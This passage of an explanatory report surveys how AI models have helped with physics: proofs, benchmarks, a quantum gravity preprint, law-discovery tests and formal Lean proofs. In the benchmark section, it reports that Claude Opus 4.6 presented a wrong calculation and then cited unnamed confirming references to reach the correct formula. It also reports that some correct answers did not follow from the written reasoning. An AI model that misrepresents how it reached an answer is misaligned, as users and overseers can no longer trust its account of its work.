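Each s and t is +1 or −1. For each m, the sign of s comes from [ij] for gluons m and m + 1, and the sign of t comes from [ij] for gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Each factor, and therefore the whole product, is +1, 0 or −1.

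OpenAI's in-house model then proved the formula. The physicists checked it by hand against a recursion, a rule that builds the amplitude for n gluons from those for fewer and is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams. They also checked that it meets conditions required of any such amplitude. For example, when the energy of one gluon falls to zero, the amplitude must become a known factor times the amplitude for the remaining gluons. These are good checks because they don't depend on how the formula was found.

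OpenAI had an interest in the result, since Kevin Weil signed the paper on its behalf and Strominger finished the work as a guest of the company. The result has since begun to appear in other work. In March, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended it to gravitons. In August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) explained why these amplitudes are generally zero and noted the exception.

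### A proof that two physicists had missed

When grains are packed densely enough, they suddenly lock together, which physicists call jamming. In 2014 Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues worked out a theory of jamming for hard spheres in a space with infinitely many dimensions, where the equations become manageable. Two of the theory's numbers, a = 0.29213… and b = 0.70787…, seemed to add up to exactly 1, but the physicists could not prove it.

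The sum matters because it connects two explanations of jamming. If a + b = 1, then α = 1/(2 + θ), where α describes how many spheres almost touch their neighbours and θ describes how rare weak forces between spheres are. Matthieu Wyart and his collaborators had derived the same relation separately, from the idea that a jammed packing is only just stable.

In *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (June 2026), Parisi and Zamponi report that Claude Opus 4.7 essentially derived the missing proof by itself. The conversation took 40 prompts. They first had Claude solve the equations numerically to high precision, and asked for a proof only at the end.

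The equations involve a probability distribution p and a curve f that falls from 1 to 0. Claude multiplied the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrated over the whole range. Nearly all the terms cancelled, leaving

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

where c is another of the theory's numbers, and D, N and K are integrals involving p and f. The 2014 work had already established that D = 2N, so the left side is zero. K is positive, because p is positive and f lies between 0 and 1. So a + b has to be 1.

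Parisi and Zamponi had never tried this approach. They had expected a deep, hidden relationship between two of the theory's functions, and they write that they neglected a simple route that was hard to see because it involved many cancellations.

Parisi and Zamponi checked the proof and found inconsistencies in an early version, which Claude corrected. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ допоміг закрити наукову суперечку, що тривала понад 10 років*, which draws on a report by Gizmodo, describes a rougher process, with many gross errors in the first draft and several rounds of checking and editing by hand. Parisi and Zamponi have published the full conversations, so anyone can check the two accounts against them. The proof also takes parts of the 2014 theory as given, including the existence of a solution of the assumed form. Numerical work supports this well, but nobody has proved it rigorously.

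### How often models succeed

Individual successes do not show how often models fail, since physicists rarely publish their failed attempts. Suvrat Raju's test on 50 unpublished research problems is better evidence, because specialists had already solved the problems. Correcting the human solutions raised GPT-6 Astra's score from near 90% to 49 out of 50, which implies that roughly four of those solutions contained mistakes.

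A score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. Rechecking only the problems where the model and the specialist disagreed can also miss mistakes they both made. Success on problems that take a specialist a day is weak evidence that a model can do research that takes months.

In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five models, all older than Astra, but described the models' mistakes in more detail. They built 106 problems from published papers by mapping how each paper's formulas depend on one another. They checked the reference solutions by analysis and, where possible, by computer.

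In the 63 Reproduce problems, a model has to derive a published result from stated premises without seeing the paper. In the 43 Discover problems, a condition of a published theory is changed, and the model has to work out the consequences, which requires noticing which of the original arguments still hold. In one of them, two pairs of solutions to an equation merge into a single group of four, and formulas that work when only one pair merges no longer apply.

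OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the five models, fully solved 43 of the Reproduce problems and 32 of the Discover problems. With tools for computer algebra and looking things up, it solved 34 Discover problems, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max solved 17, up from 8 without them.

Of the 133 incomplete answers to Reproduce problems, 78 had only one wrong part. GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% of the parts right, and the problems have 4.4 parts on average. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have gotten every part right on about 58% of the problems. It did so on 68%, so its mistakes must have clustered in certain problems. If a model got 88% of steps right and its mistakes fell at random, it would complete a 20-step derivation without error only about 8% of the time, unless it caught its own errors.

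Zhang and colleagues also sorted the wrong parts of Discover answers by main type of error. The table covers the 209 cases in which a model answered both with and without tools.

| Kind of error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Concept | 70 | 75 |
| Missing or unsupported argument | 74 | 50 |
| Derivation | 28 | 16 |

The models made just over half as many calculation errors with tools as without them, but slightly more conceptual errors. Computer algebra can correct a wrong sign but cannot detect that a model has used a formula where it does not apply. The tools may not account for all of the improvement, because the models' reasoning budgets also differed between the two settings.

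Newer models rarely make conceptual errors on shorter problems. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of the Standard Model. The problems range from hard graduate exercises to early research, and the team wrote or adapted each one to have a definite formula as its answer. GPT-6.1 Sol got all 75 right, and eleven other models scored above 95%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 57%.

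A computer algebra program compared each answer with the reference formula. When it could not confirm a match, Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the models in the test, judged whether the two were equivalent. The program confirmed only 51 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 75 answers, so the model's perfect score depends on Opus 5's judgement of the other 24. Many of the program's failures occurred because physicists use different conventions, which can make correct answers look different.

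The strongest models usually applied the right physics, but they sometimes lost a numerical factor or gave a familiar textbook formula when the problem called for a different one. In one problem, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 derived the correct expression for a charge, then multiplied it by a constant to match the usual definition of electric charge, which the problem did not use. Claude Sonnet 5 failed a problem because it did not put its correct answer in a box.

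Opus 5 also judged that, averaged over all the models, 7.2% of correct answers did not follow from the reasoning written out before them. The strongest models had almost no such cases. One problem asked for the central charge, a number that characterises a two-dimensional quantum theory, as a function of a parameter λ. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out a calculation that gives 2 for every λ, then referred to "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gave the correct formula, 1 − 3(2λ − 1)², which equals −26 when λ is 2. Presumably it remembered the formula from its training. Recalling a formula is harmless for a textbook result, but nobody could rely on it for a result that no reference contains.

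### A proposed theory of quantum gravity

Chandrasekaran's preprint of November 2026 is more ambitious, since it proposes a theory instead of working within an accepted one. He starts from a region between two light cones. In general relativity, information on the boundary of this region determines what happens inside it. Einstein's equations restrict what that information can be, and on light cones these restrictions are simple enough to solve exactly. Solving them leaves the information that can vary freely, which describes the edge where the cones meet and the gravitational waves crossing the cones.

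Chandrasekaran then turns this information into quantum operators. To describe a larger region, he covers it with smaller ones and adds up the contributions of all the quantum states on their shared boundaries. He reports that each sum is finite.

Spacetime fluctuates in a quantum theory of gravity, so he cannot assume a clock outside it. Instead, he uses light rays as clocks. A ray's reading is how far along its path it is when it reaches the edge. Gravitational waves change the reading, so a limit on the reading also limits the waves. From this he argues that a region of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states.

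The order of the steps explains why his theory gives a finite number for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons. Physicists normally expand in powers of Newton's constant G and then add up the contributions, but he adds them up first. A much simpler integral shows why the order can matter:

∫₁^∞ dx / [x(1 + Gx)] = ln(1 + 1/G)

This is finite for any positive G, but expanding in powers of G before integrating makes the leading term the integral of 1/x, which is infinite.

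The preprint also recovers results that physicists expect from any quantum theory of gravity. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole's entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements it could have, is a quarter of its surface area in units of the Planck length squared. Chandrasekaran obtains this formula and a small correction to it that Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. He also derives Einstein's equations at low energies, with the leading quantum corrections. These are checks against earlier theory, not against observations.

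The theory depends on several assumptions. Chandrasekaran assumes that it is right to solve the restrictions from Einstein's equations before introducing quantum mechanics, and that the sums over quantum states do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

Chandrasekaran, the sole author, also works for OpenAI, though the preprint's first page gives only his Stanford address. Exame reports that OpenAI supplied the computing and that GPT-6 Astra, which helped with some of the calculations and proofs, processed about 400 million tokens, or word fragments. That is roughly 300 million words, though the model probably read much of the same material many times. According to Oppenheim, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, shared the preprint online.

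Oppenheim thinks that the classical part, in which Chandrasekaran solves the restrictions on light cones, looks sound, but he objects to the quantum part. The order in which two quantities are multiplied matters in quantum mechanics but not in classical physics, so a classical theory can correspond to several quantum ones. For a particle with position x and momentum p, the classical quantity x²p² could become either xp²x or the average of x²p² and p²x². Both are legitimate, and they differ by ħ². Oppenheim adds that the restrictions can also be solved in more than one way, and that the quantum theory will almost certainly depend on which is chosen. Chandrasekaran could also have introduced quantum mechanics before imposing the restrictions, and he does not check whether that would give the same theory. In that order, one of the restrictions seems to imply that nothing ever changes with time.

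Oppenheim proposes some quick tests for any candidate theory and finds that the one in Chandrasekaran's preprint does not pass them. He thinks a theory should give the entropy of a black hole by counting its microscopic states. Chandrasekaran uses an older, indirect argument that depends on his claim that a region has finitely many states, and Oppenheim says the proof of that claim is circular. A theory should also be independent of the choice of coordinates, as general relativity is, but Chandrasekaran only assumes that his is. And it should turn into general relativity when quantum effects are negligible. Chandrasekaran argues that his theory does, but Oppenheim says he never constructs the energy operator used in that argument.

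Chandrasekaran writes that an appendix shows that a standard formulation of general relativity satisfies the axioms, but Oppenheim says that the preprint does not show that they are consistent or that any theory satisfies them. Specialists could settle this by checking the appendix, without an experiment.

Oppenheim also used AI. He asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the preprint against each one. They found 21 obstacles and concluded that the preprint solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six, and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim admits that he has not checked every detail and that it is ironic to have Anthropic's model referee work done with OpenAI's. But his objections identify specific missing steps, so other specialists can judge them without trusting him or Claude.

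### Solving a problem and choosing the principles

Physicists distinguish between solving a well-defined problem and deciding which principles a theory should rest on. The origin of relativity shows the difference. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had essentially the modern equations for how lengths and times change with motion, which he explained by matter's motion through an invisible medium, the ether. In 1905 Einstein derived the same equations without the ether, from the principles that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion and that light always travels at the same speed. His principles applied to every force, and extending them to gravity eventually led him to general relativity.

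People often describe the ability to make such choices well as scientific taste. It includes a sense of which problems deserve years of work and which assumptions to keep when a theory runs into trouble. Liu and colleagues suggest why models might be weaker at this than at mathematics. A computer can quickly check whether a proof or program is right, and companies can use the result to train a model. The merit of a physical theory may instead depend on whether it is plausible, whether it fits established theory and, eventually, what experiments show. Exame describes an easier case, in which Anthropic used Claude to look for more efficient quantum circuits. A separate program measured how well each proposal worked and what resources it needed, so Claude could try one version after another.

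Chandrasekaran divides the work in the same way. According to Exame, he says the scientist should choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge which answers matter, while the AI agents develop calculations, explore alternatives and review arguments.

The cases from 2026 fit this division only partly. Parisi and Zamponi had a fixed statement to prove, as did the mathematicians who worked on the Riemann hypothesis. But their taste led them away from the proof, because they were looking for something deep and Claude tried something plain. In the gluon case, the physicists chose the amplitude, but they had no general formula to prove until GPT-5.2 Pro proposed one, and guessing a general rule from a few examples is part of what people mean by insight.

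The quantum gravity preprint depends much more on a choice of principles, and by Chandrasekaran's account of how he works, he made that choice himself. The preprint therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could choose good principles. Oppenheim objects most to his choice of principles, because the original version of this approach stalled in the 1980s. The preprint does illustrate the risk that a model's quick calculations can make a doubtful starting point look like a well-developed theory.

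None of these physicists reports having asked a model to choose the principles, so it is unclear whether models have taste. The Discover problems come closest to testing this, because a model has to work out which arguments still hold when a premise changes, but the people who set the problems chose the new premise. A direct test would be slow, since physicists would have to let models choose research problems and then wait to see which results other physicists found useful.

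Much of the research on faster-than-light travel consists of well-defined calculations, such as working out what matter a proposed warp drive would need. Models now do this kind of task well, and one might have caught the sign error in Lentz's design years before people did. A model could also search many designs for those that come closest to satisfying the energy conditions. But these conditions are assumptions that physicists chose, and the calculations could not show whether nature obeys them.

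## Can AI systems find unknown laws from observations?

Calculations start from known laws, so a machine looking for an unknown law has to start from measurements. Computer scientists have been building programs to do this since the 1970s.

### Finding a formula in a table

In 1619 Johannes Kepler published a law relating a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit the Sun. He had six planets to work with. In this table, a is a planet's average distance from the Sun, with Earth's distance as 1, and T is its period in years.

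| Planet | a | T | a/T | a²/T | a³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.324 | 3.089 | 1.000 |

The last three columns follow the method of BACON, a program that Pat Langley developed in the late 1970s. The program divides one column by another if they rise together, and multiplies them if one rises while the other falls. Here a and T both rise, so it divides them to get a/T. That falls as a rises, so the program multiplies a by a/T to get a²/T. Since a²/T rises while a/T falls, it multiplies these to get a³/T², which is within about 0.2% of 1 for every planet. This matches Kepler's third law, T² = a³.

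Newer programs use a broader method called symbolic regression. They build formulas from adjustable numbers and symbols such as +, × and √. They test each formula against the data, keep the best ones, and change a few symbols in those to make the next batch. A formula's score combines its error with a penalty for its length, because a long enough formula can fit any data.

| Formula | Symbols | Average error on the six planets | Predicted period of Uranus |
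|---|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 37% | 19 years |
| T = a × a | 3 | 69% | 368 years |
| T = a × √a | 4 | 0.04% | 84.1 years |
| Polynomial with six fitted numbers | 21 | 0 | −594 years |

Uranus, which Kepler didn't know about, orbits the Sun in 84.0 years. The polynomial fits his six planets exactly but predicts a negative period for Uranus. The program picks the formula with the lowest score. If it adds one percentage point of error to the score for each symbol, Kepler's law scores about 4 and the polynomial 21. If it adds only a thousandth of a point, the polynomial scores lower. Data from six planets can't determine the right penalty, so researchers hold back some measurements and see which formula predicts them.

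*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tests whether language models, given real scientific data, can find a formula that predicts held-back observations better than the published one without breaking physical constraints. The models had some success but were not reliable, and they often failed to pick out the best formula among those they had produced.

A formula found this way also can't include the effect of anything that stayed constant in the data. For the moons of Jupiter, a³/T² is about 0.00095 in the same units, because the ratio depends on the mass of the central body. All six planets orbit the Sun, so a program given only this table could not discover that the central mass matters. Newton worked that out from a theory of why planets move as they do.

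### Worlds whose laws only the testers know

A language model that produces Kepler's law may have memorized it, so researchers test models on invented laws that no textbook contains. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench, a set of 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each based on an altered version of a standard law. The model chooses the experiments and has to recover the equation. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a model places test particles in a simulated world with unusual forces and watches how they move.

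In both tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not tell the models this. They put 12 models in a simulated glass room containing balls and boxes, and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. The models had up to 100 turns, in which they could push, throw and hold objects, and build apparatus such as pendulums.

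One version of the room has ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one altered law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, the strength of gravity rises and falls in a regular cycle. In a third, objects above a certain speed slow down more than they normally would, so a model that never threw anything hard would miss the change.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged each report against the hidden law and the full record of the exploration. A report counted as a discovery only if it was both correct and supported. To be correct, it had to give the whole law, including which objects the law affects and under what conditions. For it to be supported, the recorded experiments had to justify every claim as firmly as the report stated it.

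| Model | Correct | Supported | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% |
| The other seven | 0–4.8% | 0–9.5% | 0% |

The percentages are based on 42 runs per model, so Astra made seven discoveries. With so few runs, its true rate could be from about 8% to 31%. The two models with the highest number of supported reports both come from OpenAI, as does the judge, and no person checked the verdicts. Astra's lead may therefore partly reflect bias in the judge.

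Claude Opus 5 identified the law in seven runs, nearly as many as Astra, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. Yang and colleagues do not explain why. The scoring rules are part of the reason. A model can pass the correctness check by stating the right law as an untested hypothesis, and a single overconfident claim makes the whole report fail the evidence check. Opus 5 explored for 86 turns on average, compared with Astra's 39, so it probably had more claims to defend. But MiMo-V2.6-Pro used only 42 turns and also failed every time, so exploration length cannot be the whole explanation.

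Badly controlled comparisons are another likely cause. In the room with ordinary physics, DeepSeek's model pushed a ball on a grey tile and on the plain floor, saw it roll further on the tile, and concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on that room. None of those 13 came from Opus 5, which suggests that it was not reporting strange laws regardless of what it observed.

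Astra usually failed by stopping too soon. In one room it showed that two red balls attract each other, but not how the force changes with distance or whether it affects other red balls.

Astra's successes often came from following up something unexpected. In one room, a force drives the red ball north, but any push or throw switches the force off for a while. Astra saw the red ball start moving by itself, dropped the collision it had planned and measured the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but carried on with its plan. In another room, a red and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, either because they swapped colours or because each flipped to the other colour. Astra collided two red balls, which would both have turned blue if they were flipping. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

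When the researchers told Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Raising the limit to 500 turns made no difference, because Astra still stopped after about 40. When Astra couldn't build apparatus, its discovery rate fell to 4.8%. Yang and colleagues also had a model design three harder rooms by changing or combining the laws of rooms that Astra had solved. Astra made no discoveries in them, although all its reports passed the evidence check.

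### Physics without the physicists' words

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gives models plain sentences rather than a simulated room. In one world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. A block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment they let go. An object that falls for three times as long falls three times as far, not nine times as far.

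A model reads 12 such observations and has to explain them with as few rules as possible, without using words like "mass" or "acceleration". It then restates the rules precisely, uses them to predict new situations, and reviews its own work. Each stage starts a new session, and the model sees only its earlier written answers. A Claude model and a GPT model judge the results, even though Zhang also tests models from both families. If the judges disagree too often, a person settles the disagreements.

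Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five trials, GPT-5.5 passed two and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one. Gemini reintroduced F = ma in the four trials it failed. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three because its rule sets were repetitive or badly organised. On the physics alone, the three models would have passed nine of the 15 trials.

Zhang's second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things naturally move toward the ground and fire toward the sky. The models passed 6 of 15 trials. Their training text describes this theory many times, nearly always with the comment that it is wrong.

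In the third world, every directly measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, and no underlying process such as energy loss causes it. No model passed. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but often the wrong amount, because they reverted to ordinary physics. For example, a spinning wheel in this world loses 1% of its speed each second. Someone who assumed that the wheel's energy fell by 1% instead would predict a speed loss of about 0.5%, because energy is proportional to the square of speed.

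The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In each world, when a trial contained an error, the model's review reported none at least two-thirds of the time. These models are older than Astra, and five trials each is a small number. But a strong tendency to return to familiar physics would be a serious handicap in looking for new physics, where the familiar equations have to change.

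### The Einstein test

Designers of invented worlds choose laws they expect to be findable, a weakness that testing an AI on a historical discovery avoids. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) calls this the Einstein test. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), Hassabis would consider an AI that passes to be artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities people have.

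*The Einstein Test* (2025) had already proposed a version that stops just before special relativity appeared in 1905. To pass, the machine has to produce ideas that are formally equivalent to relativity or include it. A committee would review how the machine was trained, and the question must not hint at the answer, which is hard to avoid. Even asking why moving clocks run slow would give too much away, because nobody had measured this in 1905.

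The cutoff date matters a lot. A model trained on texts up to 1905 would already have Lorentz's equations and would only have to reinterpret them as Einstein did. A model trained on texts up to 1911 would have both main ingredients of general relativity: Einstein's 1907 idea that someone in free fall does not feel gravity, and the geometry of curved spaces. It would not have the equations that join them.

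People have begun to build models for such tests. *GPT-1905* has 3.3 billion adjustable settings and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers published before 1905. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presents a model with 13 billion settings, trained only on text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late for testing whether a model could discover relativity, but it would allow tests on later discoveries, such as nuclear fission in 1938.

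If a model like GPT-1905 failed, it would be hard to know why. It might have learned too little from its training text to reason well about anything. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, some 375 times as many as GPT-1905, and not enough text survives from before 1905 to close that gap. A success would also need checking, since a scanned book with the wrong date or a later preface could have put the answer in the training data.

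Hiding the names does not always stop a modern model from recognising a known theory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein's did with Lorentz's equations. The model was right 87% of the time when the names were visible and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when they were hidden. But it still got the relativity question right every time, because it could recognise the factor 1/√(1 − v²) even when the letters were changed.

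*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tries another approach, suppressing a model's memory of an algorithm and then asking the model to reinvent it. This would be much harder with relativity, because a lot of later physics depends on it, from nuclear energy to satellite clocks. A model that remembered enough of that physics could work backwards to relativity.

No AI system has convincingly passed the Einstein test. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) mention one recent attempt, *Machina Mirabilis*, but do not count any AI system as having successfully introduced a new principle in physics.

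### What might be missing

Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries into three rough categories. Category A covers new solutions and predictions, such as a weather forecast or a transistor. Category B covers new laws and formulas, such as Kepler's laws. Category C covers new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity. They find AI discoveries in A and B but none in C.

Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI has been moving away from finding formulas that people can read. Early programs like BACON produced such formulas, but the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, give accurate answers without any formula. Mayan astronomers could likewise predict eclipses without a theory of gravity. Shalyt and colleagues blame the incentives of the people who build AI systems, since prediction is rewarded immediately. They accept that some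 physical systems, perhaps including proteins, may have no simple law to find.

They think models can easily produce new ideas but lack the scientific taste to choose among them. Training teaches a model to give answers most experts find sensible, whereas Einstein worked on general relativity for most of a decade before he had much support. They suggest training models to hold on to unpopular ideas and test them. Astra's habit of stopping after 40 turns, even when it had 500, fits their view, but it may be easy to train away.

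Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, think the obstacle is deeper. Their example is Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy. In 1900, Planck assumed instead that matter exchanges light energy in fixed units, E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. They argue that no amount of data or deduction could have led him from classical physics to this assumption. They say a scientist gives up a basic rule when the consequences of keeping it become too serious, but being wrong has no consequences for a language model whose settings are fixed.

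The history of Planck's law fits Shalyt and colleagues' distinction between a formula and a principle better than it fits a theory about the consequences of error. In October 1900 Planck had a formula by Wilhelm Wien that worked at high frequencies, but new measurements showed that it failed at low ones. Wien's formula contained 1/eˣ, where x is proportional to the frequency divided by the temperature. Planck replaced this with 1/(eˣ − 1), which fitted at all frequencies. A symbolic regression program could have found that change. The harder step was finding the reason for it, which Planck looked for only afterwards, arriving at E = hν. Historians have found little sign that the infinite energy predicted by classical physics worried him.

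Balani and Panda are replying to Tom Zahavy, who argued that models cannot make Einstein's leap because they have no bodies with which to imagine falling. Another reply to Zahavy notes that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations by treating gravity as a force carried by particles. A machine might also derive them without imagining a fall, but Feynman's method used quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1911.

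Shalyt and colleagues suggest that invented worlds and historical tests could also help explain a failure to find new laws. If AI systems could find simple laws in those tests but nothing comparable in nature, the reason might be that the remaining laws are too complicated or too hard to test. The results from Yang and colleagues' glass rooms are still too weak to support that conclusion.

### Experiments that machines design

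AI systems can also help find new laws by designing better instruments. Gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO, in the United States, split a laser beam between two long tunnels and recombine it. A passing wave changes the tunnels' lengths by much less than the width of a proton, which slightly changes the recombined light.

In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published designs for gravitational-wave detectors that a computer search had found. The program started with a large grid of possible mirrors, lasers and beam splitters, and used a simulator to calculate how sensitive each arrangement would be. It kept adjusting the settings to improve sensitivity, and parts that contributed nothing dropped out. Some of the designs beat the best ones that people had proposed for the same conditions. The most successful would let astronomers detect sources up to about 3.7 times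 as far away, and so cover up to 50 times the volume of space.

Nobody has built one of these detectors, so the search has discovered nothing about nature. The simulator applies the known laws of light and quantum mechanics, so a search inside it cannot find a departure from them, but a detector like this, once built, could. One good target is the moments after two neutron stars collide, when matter is denser than any physicists can measure now.

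Machine-designed experiments have got further in optics. Krenn and his colleagues in Vienna wrote a program, Melvin, that simulated arrangements of lenses, mirrors, crystals and other parts until one produced light in a state the physicists wanted. It found a way to entangle three photons that each had three possible states, instead of the usual two, after the physicists had failed to find one. Anton Zeilinger's group built a version and reported in 2018 that it worked. The physicists studied other solutions from the program and found a new method of creating entanglement, which a group in China later demonstrated with photons that had never interacted. These effects were new in the laboratory and surprised specialists, but standard quantum mechanics predicts all of them.

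Language models are starting to do similar work. Yang and colleagues cite systems from 2026 that propose layouts for particle detectors within a set budget, and others that let a model choose which questions to investigate in an optics laboratory. A model that runs real equipment could in principle detect something its training did not cover, which is impossible in a simulator.

### Looking for oddities in real data

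Machine learning has already found new objects in old measurements. In 2017 Christopher Shallue and Andrew Vanderburg used a neural network to find an eighth planet around the star Kepler-90, in records that astronomers had already searched. The planet obeys Kepler's law like any other, so the discovery did not reveal a new law.

The closest thing so far to a new law from real data may come from dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with tiny particles floating in it. In 2025 physicists at Emory University filmed plastic particles moving in such a gas and trained a neural network to work out the forces between them. They built in some known physics, such as separate terms for drag and for the forces between particles, but did not specify the form of those forces. The network predicted the particles' accelerations very accurately. The results also confirmed in detail that the forces between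 particles are not equal and opposite. The leading particle attracts the one behind it, but the one behind repels the leader. This doesn't break Newton's laws, because the particles also exchange momentum with the surrounding gas.

The physicists also found that two common assumptions were wrong, including one about how a particle's charge grows with its size. This is new knowledge about nature from experimental data rather than a simulation. All the forces involved are electrical, though, so it is a new regularity within known physics. The finding also depended on a well-chosen experiment in which the physicists could film every particle.

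At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists usually look for a specific particle that a theory predicts, while an anomaly search looks for anything unusual. One common method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the description of a collision into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training mostly on ordinary collisions, it rebuilds those well and unusual ones badly, so a large rebuilding error marks a collision as odd. Physicists on the ATLAS experiment trained such a network on a small part of their data, selected the oddest collisions and searched nine graphs of them for a bump that could indicate a new particle. They reported no significant bump.

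Anomaly searches have therefore improved a tool but found nothing new about nature so far. Their null results are still useful because they cover possibilities that no theorist had thought to propose. However, searching in more places produces more false alarms. Chance alone produces an excess of three standard deviations about once in 740 tries, so a search of a thousand places would produce one or two on average. Particle physicists therefore require five standard deviations, about one chance in 3.5 million, and allow for the number of places searched. An AI system that could run millions of searches would need an even stricter standard, or fresh data for repeating any search that found something.

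An unusual collision may also be lost before anyone can analyse it. The collider's beams cross about 40 million times a second, and the experiments can store only a tiny fraction of the results. Electronic filters select what to keep within a few millionths of a second, mostly by rules that physicists wrote with known kinds of particle in mind. In 2024 the CMS experiment added neural networks that also keep collisions that look unusual. Physicists still have to work out what caused each strange event, and many turn out to be detector faults.

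Cosmologists use machine learning to estimate quantities such as the density of matter from the way galaxies cluster. Training a network requires thousands of simulated universes, which take a lot of computing time, especially when they include new physics. In transfer learning, the network first learns from many simulations of the standard model of cosmology, then from a smaller number in which, say, gravity differs from general relativity. Adrian Bayer and other cosmologists found that this could greatly reduce the number of new simulations needed.

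They also found that the early training could make the network worse at recognising new physics, especially when the new physics has much the same effect as a familiar quantity. For example, neutrinos with a total mass of 0.1 electronvolts would smooth out the small-scale clustering of matter by about as much as a 3% reduction in the overall clumpiness of the universe. A network that has only seen massless neutrinos learns to attribute all such smoothing to lower clumpiness, and it may keep doing so after it has seen neutrinos with mass. Gemini made a similar mistake when it used F = ma in a world where it did not hold.

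This work used simulated universes, so it improved a tool but found nothing new about the real universe. The same is true of a formula that Shalyt and colleagues cite as an AI discovery, which predicts how concentrated dark matter is from the masses of nearby structures. The formula came from simulations that already contained the standard laws of gravity. Before relying on transfer learning to look for new physics, cosmologists can hide a known effect in simulated data and compare how well the network detects it with and without the early training, though this works only for effects they have already thought of.

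## Checking proofs that no human has followed

Checking a mathematical proof is simpler than checking a law of nature because it requires no observations. But in 2026 length became the difficulty. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take 16 years. Mathematicians who accept the result rely on programs that checked it.

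### How Lean checks a proof

Lean users write definitions and theorems, as well as proofs, in its formal language. This example defines even numbers and proves that the sum of two of them is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
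```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def IsEven …` | For a whole number n (0, 1, 2 and so on), "n is even" means that there is a number k with n = 2k. `Prop` marks this as a statement, which can be true or false. |
| `theorem even_add_even …` | Names the theorem and lists its assumptions: two numbers a and b, a proof `ha` that a is even, and a proof `hb` that b is even. |
| `IsEven (a + b) := by` | Gives the conclusion. The proof starts after `by`. |
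| `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha` | Splits the proof that a is even into the number k and the fact a = 2k, which gets the name `hk`. |
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb` | Does the same for b, with the number m. |
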